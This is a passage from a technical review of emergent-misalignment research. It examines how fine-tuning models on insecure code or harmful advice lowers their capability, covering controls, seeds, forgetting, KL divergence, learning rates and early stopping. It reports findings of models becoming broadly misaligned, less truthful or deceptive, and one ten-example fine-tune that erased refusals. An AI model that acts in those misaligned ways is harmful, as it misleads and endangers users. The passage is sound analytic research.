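None of these intervals separates the effect of the data from chance variation between training runs. Domingues and colleagues did one run per dataset, so they cannot measure how much scores vary with the seed, and they acknowledge that their intervals leave this out.

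The number of seeds needed depends on how much scores vary between repeated runs. Detecting an excess loss of 1.5 points in one model on one dataset takes about 7 runs of each kind if the standard deviation is 1 point, and about 28 if it is 2 points. Both figures assume that the tests are long enough that the choice of items doesn't matter.

The problem is less severe for the overall average, because the 104 pairs contain many separate training runs and good and bad luck should partly cancel out. But the cancellation may be incomplete, because the misaligning fine-tunes all used seed 0, so each model's thirteen runs probably began from the same random LoRA weights. If those weights were a poor starting point for Ministral-3-14B, they could have lowered its score in all thirteen runs. The losses in Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B are much too large to come from the choice of test questions,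 but part of them could come from an unlucky start. Retraining both models with several other seeds would settle this with little compute.

If a control shared a seed with its misaligning counterpart, some of this bad luck would affect both and cancel out of the excess loss. The paper's statements about seeds conflict, so it is unclear whether that happened.

Results on TruthfulQA suggest that the seed can affect benchmark scores. Schreiber and Goldstein trained their open models on secure and insecure code and compared the two versions on this test. The insecure-code version was significantly less truthful with at least one seed in nine models, but with both seeds in only four of those nine. These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement between seeds, because a difference can be significant in one run and just miss the threshold in the next. Still, a researcher using only one seed would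 have classified several of these models differently depending on the seed.

### Other studies with a control

According to Gupta and colleagues, Betley and colleagues reported that in the original experiment with insecure code, scores on certain standard benchmarks did not drop much after fine-tuning. If this total loss is close to zero, the excess loss must be too, unless harmless training improves the score. Gupta and colleagues consider these benchmarks too narrow a check, and say that few studies of emergent misalignment have tested a wider range of abilities.

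Harmless training can improve a score. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, the starting model scored 75.5% on TruthfulQA, the secure-code control 83.0% and the insecure-code model 63.5%. The total loss is 12 points, the generic damage is −7.5 points and the excess loss is 19.5 points. Comparing the insecure-code model only with the starting model would underestimate the effect of the insecure code by more than a third.

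An excess of 19.5 points is thirteen times the EMERGE average, but the two figures measure different things. TruthfulQA scores depend on honesty as well as ability, and the same insecure-code model scored 23 points below its control on a test of deception. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning on insecure code makes GPT-4o less truthful, but weak evidence that it makes the model less able. Showing a loss of ability would require a test such as arithmetic, where the model's disposition has less effect on its answers.

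In a smaller experiment, models trained on secure code scored lower on IFEval than models trained on insecure code. Naik, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent (Mis)Alignment*, fine-tuned an Amazon code model that had no alignment training. They used four datasets of about 3,000 examples, all with malicious prompts, such as requests for code with a security flaw. The answers contained either secure or insecure code, with or without an educational explanation. The model trained on plain secure code scored lowest, followed by secure code with an explanation, insecure code with an explanation, and plain insecure code.

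If secure code were the control, the excess loss here would be negative. But the malicious prompts reverse the roles of the datasets. A model that writes insecure code on request is doing what the user asked, whereas one that writes secure code instead is learning to disregard part of the request. The second model unsurprisingly becomes worse at following instructions in general. Naik and colleagues also found that it became safer, and they interpret the lower IFEval score as a tradeoff for that safety.

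The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the cost of emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to innocent requests. It does show a weakness of IFEval as a measure of ability, because fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's willingness to follow instructions as well as its ability to do so. In EMERGE, the nearly unchanged IFEval score might reflect a small loss of ability offset by a greater willingness to comply. The evidence from Naik and colleagues is limited in any case, because they tested only one model.

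*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* has a better design for comparing good and bad advice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect advice in each subject, with three seeds for each version, and found broad misalignment only after the incorrect advice. Scoring such models on arithmetic and science questions would directly estimate how much ability varies between seeds. It would also show whether subtly wrong advice, which looks more like good advice, reduces ability less than obviously wrong advice.

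The educational dataset, in which the user openly asks for vulnerable code, remains the largest gap. Domingues and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. The closest substitutes are two models that Naik and colleagues trained on answers with explanations, whose general ability they tested only with IFEval. In that training data, the educational purpose appears in the model's answer and the request is still malicious, so the scores cannot show whether training on insecure code reduces a model's ability less when the user has a legitimate reason to ask for it.

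## Catastrophic forgetting and distance from the original model

Harmless fine-tuning did not reduce the EMERGE models' capability on average. This rules out ordinary forgetting as the source of the 1.5-point excess only if the harmful and harmless runs moved each model about equally far from its starting point. If learning harmful answers takes a larger change, a model may forget more for that reason alone, and comparing it with the harmless runs would not show whether this had happened.

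### How training on one task harms another

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so an update that lowers the loss on medical answers can raise the loss on arithmetic problems. Since the fine-tuning data contains no arithmetic, later gradients don't correct for this increase.

Let *g* be the gradient of the new-task loss, *h* the gradient of the old-task loss and *η* the learning rate. One update changes the weights by −*η* × *g*, and for a small step

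change in old-task loss ≈ −*η* × (*g* · *h*)

The dot product *g* · *h* multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Whether it is positive or negative, the update lowers the new loss, but the old loss falls only if the dot product is positive and rises if it is negative.

Suppose a model has only two weights, *u* and *v*. The old task requires *u* + *v* = 2, with a loss of (*u* + *v* − 2)², and the new task requires *u* = 0, with a loss of *u*². The model starts at *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.8. The new-task gradient is then (2, 0), the old-task gradient is (−0.4, −0.4), and their dot product is −0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives a predicted rise of 0.08 in the old-task loss. The update lowers *u* to 0.8, which raises the old-task loss by 0.12, from 0.04 to 0.16. The extra 0.04 comes from the curvature of the loss, which the formula leaves out.

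If training continues until *u* reaches zero, the old-task loss rises to 1.44. Setting *u* = 0 and *v* = 2 would solve both tasks, but the new task doesn't depend on *v*, so its gradient never changes *v*. Only training on examples of the old task could have changed it.

The curvature matters most for abilities that the model has already learned well. If *v* had started at 1, the old-task loss and its gradient would have been zero, so the formula would have predicted no damage. But the same update would still have raised the loss to 0.04, and an update twice as long would have raised it to 0.16. Near a minimum like this, damage grows with the square of the distance travelled, which is one reason to expect distance to predict forgetting.

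Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, explain the damage in terms of features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that stand for such things as a topic or a grammatical role. They assume that a model has far more features than dimensions to hold them, so the directions can't all be at right angles. When a later part of the model reads off one feature, it also picks up some of the others:

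reading = strength of the feature + sum of (strength of each other active feature × its overlap with this one)

An active feature of strength 1 adds 0.05 to the reading if the overlap is 0.05, and 0.4 if it is 0.4. This seldom matters in varied text, where two independent features that each occur in 1% of passages occur together in only 0.01%. Narrow fine-tuning data, however, can activate the same features together in almost every example. According to this account, training then merges their directions, which reduces interference on the new task but increases it on tasks where only one of the features should be active. The interference shifts the scores of the candidate next tokens, and the model makes a mistake if a wrong token scores higher than the right one.

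The derivation makes simplifying assumptions, including that each layer is approximately linear and that every feature has its own row of weights. If the account is right, narrow data does damage whether or not its content is harmful, and a control model trained on harmless data about the same subject should suffer most of the same damage. Data that answers every medical question with harmful advice might also merge the features for medicine and harm, which the control data would not do, but this is a conjecture.

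### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, claim that a single measure of distance predicts how much a model forgets. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the starting model's output probabilities *p* and the fine-tuned model's probabilities *q*:

KL = sum over possible outputs of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.5 each afterwards, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. It is about 0.83 if the probabilities swap and zero if they stay the same. Shenfeld and colleagues average the divergence over prompts from the new task, so the calculation needs no data on the abilities that the model might lose.

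They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction following. As accuracy on the new task rose, the other scores fell under supervised fine-tuning but barely changed under reinforcement learning. Larger versions, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same tradeoff under supervised fine-tuning on chemistry. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can also kept more of its skill with drawers under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning.

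The often-cited fit of R² = 0.96 comes from a toy experiment called ParityMNIST, not from a language model. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone to classify them as even or odd. They measured forgetting by how well the network still recognised clothing. The fit covers about 500 trained networks per method, including networks saved partway through training. For the language models, the same kind of quadratic curve gives an R² of 0.71.

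Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of accuracy and KL divergence, and point out that the errors around the curve average zero. But the errors of any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero, whether they come from noise or from a real influence that KL divergence doesn't capture.

The toy experiment provides better evidence that distance causes forgetting. An even digit counts as correctly classified if the network outputs any even label, so many sets of training labels are equally correct. One version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another kept the network's existing probabilities for the correct labels and rescaled them to add up to 1, which gives the correct solution closest to the original network in KL divergence. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than any other method, including reinforcement learning.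 The amount of forgetting differed between sets of labels even though all of them were correct and harmless.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared each update in this experiment with the gradient of the clothing loss. Updates that caused a larger KL change tended to point more in the direction that raises this loss, in line with the first-order formula. Other measures of distance predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 for changes in the weights and about 0.5 for changes in internal activity. Shenfeld and colleagues still say they lack an explanation of why a large KL shift on one task disrupts others.

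### Where the relation weakens or reverses

Other experiments with language models have found a looser relation. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the average drop on other tasks, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. The correlation matches the 18 results published for two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, each trained in three ways on three tasks.

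The value is low partly because it pools the tasks. The divergences reach 1,255 on Countdown, an arithmetic game, but only 48 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although the drops in ability are similar. The divergences are probably totals over whole answers, which would make them larger for tasks with long answers. When each task is analyzed separately, the same results give correlations of 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, each from six fine-tunes.

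These higher correlations come mainly from the contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which hardly moved the models. A misaligning fine-tune and its control both use supervised fine-tuning, so the differences among supervised runs matter more here. Chen and colleagues trained each model, in separate runs, on its own correct answers and on those of a larger Llama model. In four of the six comparisons between these runs, the run with the larger divergence forgot less. After training on MMLU questions, for example, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks at a divergence of 39, but 28.9 points at a divergence of 48.

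Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the relation between KL divergence and forgetting on models that learned new facts from two sets of documents: 5,000 invented news passages and 3,226 biomedical documents. The table gives the correlation, which is positive if models that moved further from the original model forgot more.

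| Model and ability | News passages | Biomedical documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | +0.22 | −0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | +0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instruction following | +0.51 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | +0.50 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six runs, so it must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant. None of the eight does, which makes them weak evidence both for the original claim, where they are positive, and for a reversal, where they are negative. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting overall, which leaves less variation for any measure to predict.

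The relation might hold within one dataset but not across several because it depends on the direction in which the weights move. For small changes, KL divergence on the new task and damage to a well-learned old task both grow with the square of the distance moved, but the ratio between them varies with direction. Runs on the same data probably move the weights in similar directions and so lie near a single curve. Harmful and harmless answers may push the weights in different directions, and then equal KL would not guarantee equal forgetting.

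The pattern of lost abilities is also evidence about the cause. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning did the most damage to skills that a model had gained after its initial training, mainly instruction following, mathematics and coding. The correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was at least 0.83 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. In EMERGE, the drop in arithmetic fits this pattern, but the science score fell almost as much, and instruction following barely changed. This is some evidence that ordinary forgetting is not the whole explanation, but it is weak because Padmanabhan and colleagues trained all the weights on documents, whereas EMERGE used LoRA and chat answers, and practice at answering users may protect instruction following.

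### Completions the model already finds likely

A model needs to change less to learn an answer it was already likely to give. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) uses perplexity, the exponential of the average token loss, to measure how likely the model was to give an answer. The three-token completion from the introduction, with an average loss of 0.80, has a perplexity of about 2.2. A completion the model predicts perfectly has a perplexity of 1.

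They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on short Python problems in every run, but varied the source of the answers. They then tested the models on mathematics, database queries and science questions.

| Training answers | Perplexity for Llama | Llama's change on other tasks | Gemma's change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | 4.83 | −34.7% | −38.2% |
| Human solutions reworded by the model | 1.69 | −5.3% | −3.2% |
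| The model's own correct solutions | 1.16 | +3.1% | −8.1% |

The changes are percentages of the starting scores, not percentage points. The mathematics data gave a similar result for Llama, which lost 14.1% after training on human solutions and gained 0.3% after training on its own.

In another test, Wu and colleagues kept the human solutions but excluded from the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5, which means the starting model gave it a probability below 0.40. These tokens made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total. With them excluded, the change on other tasks shrank to −0.2% for Llama and +0.4% for Gemma, so a minority of low-probability tokens seems to cause most of the damage.

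A comparison with random masking weakens that conclusion. Masking a random quarter of the tokens reduced Gemma's loss from 38.2% to 8.6%, and masking the most predictable quarter reduced it to 7.9%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on which tokens were masked. Gemma also became worse at programming after the unmasked run, so that run probably did harm beyond ordinary forgetting.

Training on familiar answers does not reduce forgetting in every experiment. In the MMLU comparison above, Chen and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B forgot more after training on its own correct answers than on the larger model's. Padmanabhan and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-7B reword the news passages before they trained it on them, and its instruction-following score fell by 16.8 points, compared with 14.9 for the original wording. Familiar text makes the first updates smaller, but a high learning rate can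 still move the model far from the original.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had the model generate new answers at the start of every epoch instead of only once. The model then forgot little or nothing and still learned the task about as well. Answers that were likely at the start of training may become less likely as the model changes, and generating new ones avoids this.

### Whether harmful answers move a model further

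Instruction tuning favours sound advice, so the starting model should assign lower probability to harmful completions than to harmless ones. The misaligning run could therefore end further from the starting model than the control does, and part or all of the excess capability loss could be ordinary forgetting. This is an inference from how developers train these models and from experiments on harmless data, not from measurements of perplexity or KL divergence for paired misaligning and benign datasets.

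Ordinary forgetting can easily be large enough to produce an excess of 1.5 points. When Chen and colleagues trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on correct answers from a larger model, scores on other tasks dropped by 5.6 to 38.5 points. EMERGE used milder training, but if its harmful runs went beyond the range in which forgetting is negligible, a modest difference in distance from the original model would be enough.

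The difference in distance probably varies between datasets. In the insecure-code example from the introduction, the flaw is a missing backslash, and nearly every other token could also appear in a secure version. The average perplexity of insecure code may therefore be only slightly higher than that of secure code, unless the flaws span many tokens. The gap could be larger for bad medical advice, which can contain a false claim in every sentence. It may still narrow within an answer, because the model may assign a higher probability to bad advice that follows other bad advice.

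In some pairs, the harmless answers might even be less likely than the harmful ones. If another model wrote the harmless answers in an unfamiliar style while the harmful answers used plain, common phrasing, the difference in style could outweigh the difference in content.

Researchers could check this without fine-tuning by comparing the starting model's losses on the two sets of completions, ideally token by token, since an average can obscure a few very unlikely tokens. The results could also help explain why the six advice datasets in EMERGE reduced ability much more than the six persona-vector datasets. If forgetting is responsible, the completions in the advice datasets should be much less likely under the starting model, and their controls should show a smaller rise in perplexity.

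### Correcting the excess loss for distance

If researchers know how much damage harmless training does at each distance from the original model, they can estimate how much capability the misaligning fine-tune would have lost from distance alone. One way to measure that damage is to train the control several times with increasing strength, recording KL divergence per token on the same prompts for every run. The numbers below are invented.

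| Run | KL divergence | Capability loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Control, usual settings | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Control, stronger training | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Control, still stronger | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Control, strongest | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Misaligning fine-tune, usual settings | 0.3 | 2.5 |

A model that has not moved has lost nothing, so the fitted line should pass through zero. Its least-squares slope is the sum of KL × loss over the four controls, divided by the sum of KL²:

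slope = 1.5 / 0.30 = 5 points per unit of KL

At the misaligning fine-tune's divergence of 0.3, the line predicts 1.5 points of generic damage. The usual comparison subtracts only the 0.6 points lost by the control with the same settings, which leaves an excess of 1.9 points. Subtracting 1.5 instead leaves 1.0 point that distance does not explain. The other 0.9 points of the apparent excess arise because the misaligned model moved farther from the original model than the control did.

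The correction needs harmless fine-tuning runs that move the model at least as far from the original as the misaligning run does, because a line fitted only to short distances may be wrong at longer ones. Training on sound advice to which the original model already assigns high probability may not move it far enough at ordinary settings. Stronger training can, but a high learning rate may itself cause damage. Odd but harmless data can also move the model far enough, but it may shift the weights in a different direction and can slightly misalign the model.

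Random error in the KL estimates flattens the fitted line and makes the correction too small. Random error in the ability scores doesn't bias the line, but with tests as short as those in EMERGE, it can easily hide a 1-point remainder.

Researchers can avoid fitting a line by saving checkpoints of both models during training and comparing those with the same KL divergence. In the invented example, they would compare the ordinary control with a checkpoint of the misaligning fine-tune at a divergence of 0.1. But that checkpoint might have learned too little from the bad data to be misaligned yet, and then researchers couldn't use the comparison to measure how much misalignment itself reduces capability.

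### When the correction removes too much

A model can't start giving harmful answers without changing its output probabilities, so some of the distance is part of becoming misaligned. Suppose learning the style of the answers accounts for 0.1 of the 0.3 divergence, and switching from sound to harmful advice accounts for the other 0.2. If this switch causes forgetting, the corrected figure leaves out a consequence of training the model to be harmful. The full 1.9 points would then be the better estimate of that consequence, provided the two runs don't differ in any other way that matters.

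Over-correction is a smaller problem for emergent misalignment specifically. KL divergence on the training prompts mainly reflects the narrow behaviour that the data teaches, such as bad medical advice on medical questions. A model could learn that behaviour and diverge just as much on those prompts, yet stay aligned everywhere else. Measuring the divergence on unrelated questions instead would make over-correction worse, because broad misalignment changes the answers to those questions.

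Whether to use the corrected or uncorrected excess therefore depends on the purpose. The uncorrected excess is useful to a developer who wants to know how much ability a model loses when someone trains it on harmful data. The argument that training tends to eliminate misaligned dispositions should rest on the corrected excess, because it concerns the ability a model loses by having such a disposition. Skills forgotten while the model becomes misaligned are not a lasting loss of that kind if later training can restore them and leave the disposition in place.

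## Learning rate, training length and dataset size

Researchers choose a learning rate, a batch size, a dataset and a number of passes through it, but they can't directly set how far the model moves from its starting point. That distance depends on these choices and on what the data contains. A misaligning fine-tune and its control can therefore share every setting and still differ in training strength, meaning how strongly the training changes each model.

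### What each setting changes

The update rule in the introduction, learning rate × gradient, describes the simplest kind of training. Domingues and colleagues use AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales the gradient for each weight:

change in a weight ≈ learning rate × (average recent gradient / typical size of recent gradients)

If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign, the ratio is close to 1 and the weight moves by about the learning rate at every step, however small the gradient is. If the sign keeps changing, the ratio is close to 0 and the weight hardly moves. Under AdamW, the small size of the gradients from familiar answers therefore matters less than the simple rule implies, and less than whether successive batches push a weight the same way.

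The sum of the learning rates over all steps is a rough upper limit on how far one weight can move. In EMERGE the learning rate rises briefly to 0.00001 and then falls linearly, so its average is about half the peak. The limit is therefore about 0.00037 for a run of 74 steps and 0.00055 for one of 110.

With LoRA, the scaling factor *s* also matters. *B* starts at zero, so the early change in the adapted matrix is proportional to the learning rate times *s*. EMERGE uses a factor of 11.3, so its learning rate of 0.00001 initially has the same effect as a rate of about 0.00006 with the conventional factor of 2. Learning rates from different papers can be compared only if the papers also give the scaling factor.

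The number of steps depends on three other quantities:

steps = examples × epochs / examples per batch

Dataset size, number of epochs and number of steps are easy to confuse because changing one usually changes another. The runs below are invented and use batches of 60 examples.

| Run | Different examples | Epochs | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 1,500 | 4 | 100 |
| C | 6,000 | 4 | 400 |
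| D | 1,500 | 1 | 25 |

Comparing A with B is a better test of dataset size than comparing A with D. A and B take the same number of steps, so a difference between them must come from the number of different examples or from the repetition that a small dataset requires. D trains for only a quarter as many steps, so if it does less damage, the cause could be less variety or less training. C trains for longer than A but also repeats its examples. A 400-step run without repetition would need 24,000 examples.

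Stopping A after 25 steps does not reproduce D either. If the learning rate declines to zero over each run, D's rate has reached zero by step 25, while A's is still at about three quarters of its peak.

### Learning rate and general ability

A higher learning rate can reduce general ability even when the model learns the new task equally well. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each (two versions of OLMo, plus Hubble and Gemma 3) on conversations with an assistant, at a range of learning rates. Every model's average score on six tests of general ability fell. At any given training loss, it fell more in the runs with higher learning rates.

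Rofin and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2026), who similarly found that a low learning rate partly prevents forgetting and gives a better balance between the new task and other abilities.

They attribute this to diminishing returns from larger steps. Within a single step, the internal change in the model grows roughly in proportion to the learning rate, while the fall in the loss grows more slowly. Suppose a small step causes 1 unit of internal change and lowers the loss by 0.10, and a step twice as large causes 2 units but lowers the loss by only 0.16. Lowering the loss by 0.80 then takes either eight small steps, which cause 8 units of change in total, or five large steps, which cause 10 units.

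Internal change was measured by finding the directions in which a model's activity varies most, before and after fine-tuning, and averaging the angles between the two sets. The average is zero if the sets span the same space. At equal training loss, it was larger after training at a higher learning rate, and most of that difference appeared early in the run.

Rofin and colleagues argue that distance cannot trivially explain the difference in forgetting, because all the runs reached the same training loss. But two runs can match on loss and still differ in distance. Equal loss means only that the models assign the training answers the same average log-probability, and the models trained at higher rates had changed more internally.

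The result may not carry over fully to emergent misalignment, because it comes from small models without instruction tuning. The models in EMERGE were already instruction-tuned and were 4 to 70 times as large.

A learning rate that is mild for one model may also damage another. Rofin and colleagues link forgetting to sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves around the model's current weights. They argue that lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining leaves a model in a sharper region, where later fine-tuning makes it forget more. This fragility probably doesn't explain why Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B lost so much ability in EMERGE. A fragile model should also lose ability after harmless training, and the overall control average suggests that these two probably did not.

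A misaligning fine-tune and its control use the same learning rate, so comparing them cancels out the damage that the rate does to both. The rate can still affect the excess loss. If harmful data pushes the weights more consistently in one direction than the control data does, a higher learning rate may widen the gap between the two models, and a lower one may close it. An excess measured at one learning rate is therefore weak evidence about the excess at others. Repeating both runs at two or three rates would show how much the excess depends on the rate.

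### Forgetting early in a run

Damage does not always grow steadily with the number of steps. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a new language model on facts about 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps, then recovered to about 20% over many thousands more.

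The facts had mostly survived. After one pass through half of the old questions, the model answered nearly all of the other half correctly, and this recovered accuracy was 96% even at the end of training on the new people. The early steps had mainly disrupted how the model used its knowledge to answer.

If forgetting happens this early, stopping a run somewhat sooner helps little. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of their model with the bottom eight layers frozen, which left it with 39.7% accuracy on the old questions. Stopping that run once accuracy on the new task passed 99% raised this only to 42.5%. Their model was synthetic and the new task closely resembled the old one, so the 150 steps are not a guide to other experiments. But a short fine-tune can do most of its damage in the first steps.

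### When misalignment appears

Misalignment from insecure code seems to appear later in training. Schreiber and Goldstein followed it through training in twelve open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, and also tested GPT-4o. They measured it as the secure-code model's alignment score minus the insecure-code model's. This difference was significant on both seeds for two open models and on only one seed for three others. Larger models tended to show bigger differences, with a correlation of 0.67 across all thirteen models, but this depends on the few models above 200 billion parameters.

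Subtracting the control changed one of the study's conclusions. Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment after training on insecure code (correlation −0.60). But starting alignment did not predict the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code models (correlation −0.15, well within chance). The better-aligned models were probably just more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Comparing only with the starting model would have made this sensitivity look like a feature of emergent misalignment, and capability scores could mislead in the same way.

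To find out when misalignment appears, Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during its single pass through the data. They say they did so every five steps, although the steps they list for this analysis are all multiples of four. At each checkpoint they compared the insecure-code model with its secure-code counterpart, and they measured how much of the task it had learned:

task progress = (security score at start − security score now) / (security score at start − security score at end)

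The security score falls as the model learns to write insecure code. The checkpoint labelled safe was the first one, working backwards from the end of training, that showed no significant difference in alignment.

| Model | Last safe step of 40 (and task learned), first seed | Last safe step of 40 (and task learned), second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | step 24 (96.6%) | step 12 (75.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | step 8 (93.3%) | step 8 (100%) |
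| Llama-3.1-70B | no misalignment found | step 28 (87.2%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | no misalignment found | step 32 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | no misalignment found | step 36 (98.5%) |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task at the last safe checkpoint, and in five of the seven runs they had learned at least 90%. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training past the point where the model has learned its task, and that stopping early usually avoids it.

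"Late" here means after the model has learned the task, which can still be early in the training run. DeepSeek-V3.1 was still safe at step 8 and became misaligned soon afterwards, with four fifths of the run remaining. By step 8, at 128 examples per step, about 1,000 examples had taught it to write insecure code without a detectable change in its general alignment.

The safe checkpoints are probably somewhat less safe than their name suggests. The selection method treats a difference that just misses significance as no difference, and because it searches backwards from the end of training, it favours late checkpoints where the difference happens to dip. Early stopping may also leave misalignment that ordinary prompts do not reveal. When Schreiber and Goldstein added system prompts that told Qwen3-235B to be malicious, evil or insecure, the early-stopped model gave misaligned answers 43% to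 48% of the time, about twice the rate of the secure-code control and close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53%.

For DeepSeek-V3.1, the same test showed that the secure-code control was itself misaligned. Under a prompt telling the model to be evil, 45% of the early-stopped model's answers were misaligned, compared with 36% for the control and 74% for the fully trained model. But the control also gave misaligned answers 22% of the time without a system prompt, and 60% to 64% of the time when the prompt referred to code, so finding no significant difference from it does not show that a DeepSeek-V3.1 model is aligned.

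OpenAI's fine-tuning service gives customers no checkpoints suitable for this analysis, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered GPT-4o's learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The gap between the secure-code and insecure-code models shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, a reduction of 76.5%, while the model kept 97.7% of its skill at the task. They tried only one reduced rate. The number of steps presumably stayed the same, so the lower rate also meant much less training overall, and the result can't show whether the rate itself or the reduced training made the difference.

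None of these experiments measured general ability. The 93% and 97.7% figures refer to skill at writing insecure code, and the other tests covered alignment, truthfulness, deception, refusal and behavior in text-based games. A checkpoint that Schreiber and Goldstein call safe could already have lost some arithmetic or science knowledge, especially if forgetting happens as early as it did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

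Of their measures, truthfulness is the closest to ability. It fell significantly in 13 runs on insecure code, compared with 7 for alignment, and it followed task progress more closely than alignment did. Early stopping avoided the fall in 11 of the 13, and those models still learned 99% of the task on average. In the other two, truthfulness fell before the models had learned much of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned 5.9% of it at its last safe checkpoint (step 3), and Llama-3.1-70B had learned none of it at its own (step 12).

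### Harmful advice and the training loss

Early stopping did not preserve alignment when models were fine-tuned on bad medical advice. All twelve open models became misaligned. The average safe checkpoint came at 38.6% of progress, and no safe checkpoint came at 90% or more. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the contrast to subject matter, since reckless medical advice is close to the questions about harm in their alignment test.

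Part of the contrast may come from measuring progress differently on the two datasets, by the model's skill on insecure code and by training loss on medical advice. Skill reaches its maximum once the model writes insecure code reliably, while loss can keep falling as the model matches the wording of the answers more closely. The same checkpoint could therefore count as 95% complete by skill and 60% by loss. Plotting the insecure-code checkpoints against training loss would show how much of the contrast remains.

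Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment closely tracks training loss, rising as the loss falls in most combinations of model and dataset. They then tried to break this link by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, some declining smoothly and others rising and falling in cycles. The correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful subjects and 0.51 on 200 ordinary user questions, so runs with a lower loss still tended to be less aligned.

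Zhang and colleagues also looked for runs that had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than another run. The largest alignment advantage in such a pair was about 17 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions, but only about 2 points on the 320 questions, so the apparent exceptions were mostly noise.

This conflicts with the GPT-4o result less than it seems to. The example schedules peaked at 0.00001 or 0.00003, a threefold range, while Schreiber and Goldstein cut the default rate by a factor of more than thirty. The data also differed, and financial advice resembles the medical advice for which early stopping also failed. On present evidence, gentler training can teach a model to write insecure code without making it broadly misaligned, but it can't do the same for harmful advice. Zhang and colleagues did not test general ability either, so it is not known whether general ability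 follows the training loss in the same way.

### How many different examples it takes

The checkpoint results give a rough idea of how much data a model needs before it becomes misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 needed more than about 1,000 insecure-code examples. For medical advice, the last safe checkpoints were between steps 1 and 4, or about 130 to 500 examples if the batch size was the same as for code. Other researchers have reported emergent misalignment from the 200 scatological examples described earlier.

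We cannot tell from these figures how many different examples are necessary, because in a single pass the number of examples rises with the number of steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 might have become misaligned just as quickly if Schreiber and Goldstein had trained it on the same 1,000 examples several times. Separating the effect of more steps from that of new examples requires a comparison like the one between runs A and B above.

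Very few examples can be enough when a fine-tune only has to undo refusals. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten epochs on ten examples that gave the assistant a new, unconditionally obedient identity. The model's score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Ten epochs on ten refusals then brought it back to about 99%. The result shows how much repeated training on a tiny dataset can change a model, although obeying harmful requests is not the same as emergent misalignment.

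Dataset size seems to matter little for capability loss within the range the EMERGE datasets cover. The six advice datasets have 6,000 examples each. The persona-vector datasets did much less damage on average, although some are larger, with about 10,000 examples for medicine and 13,000 for politics. The number of training steps also depends on the length of the examples, but the medical run would have taken fewer steps than the advice runs only if its examples were less than 60% as long.

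### Equal settings, unequal training

Training length can also differ within a pair. EMERGE sizes its batches in tokens, so the run with the longer examples takes more steps. The extra damage from those steps makes the excess loss look too small if that run is the control, and too large if it is the misaligning fine-tune.

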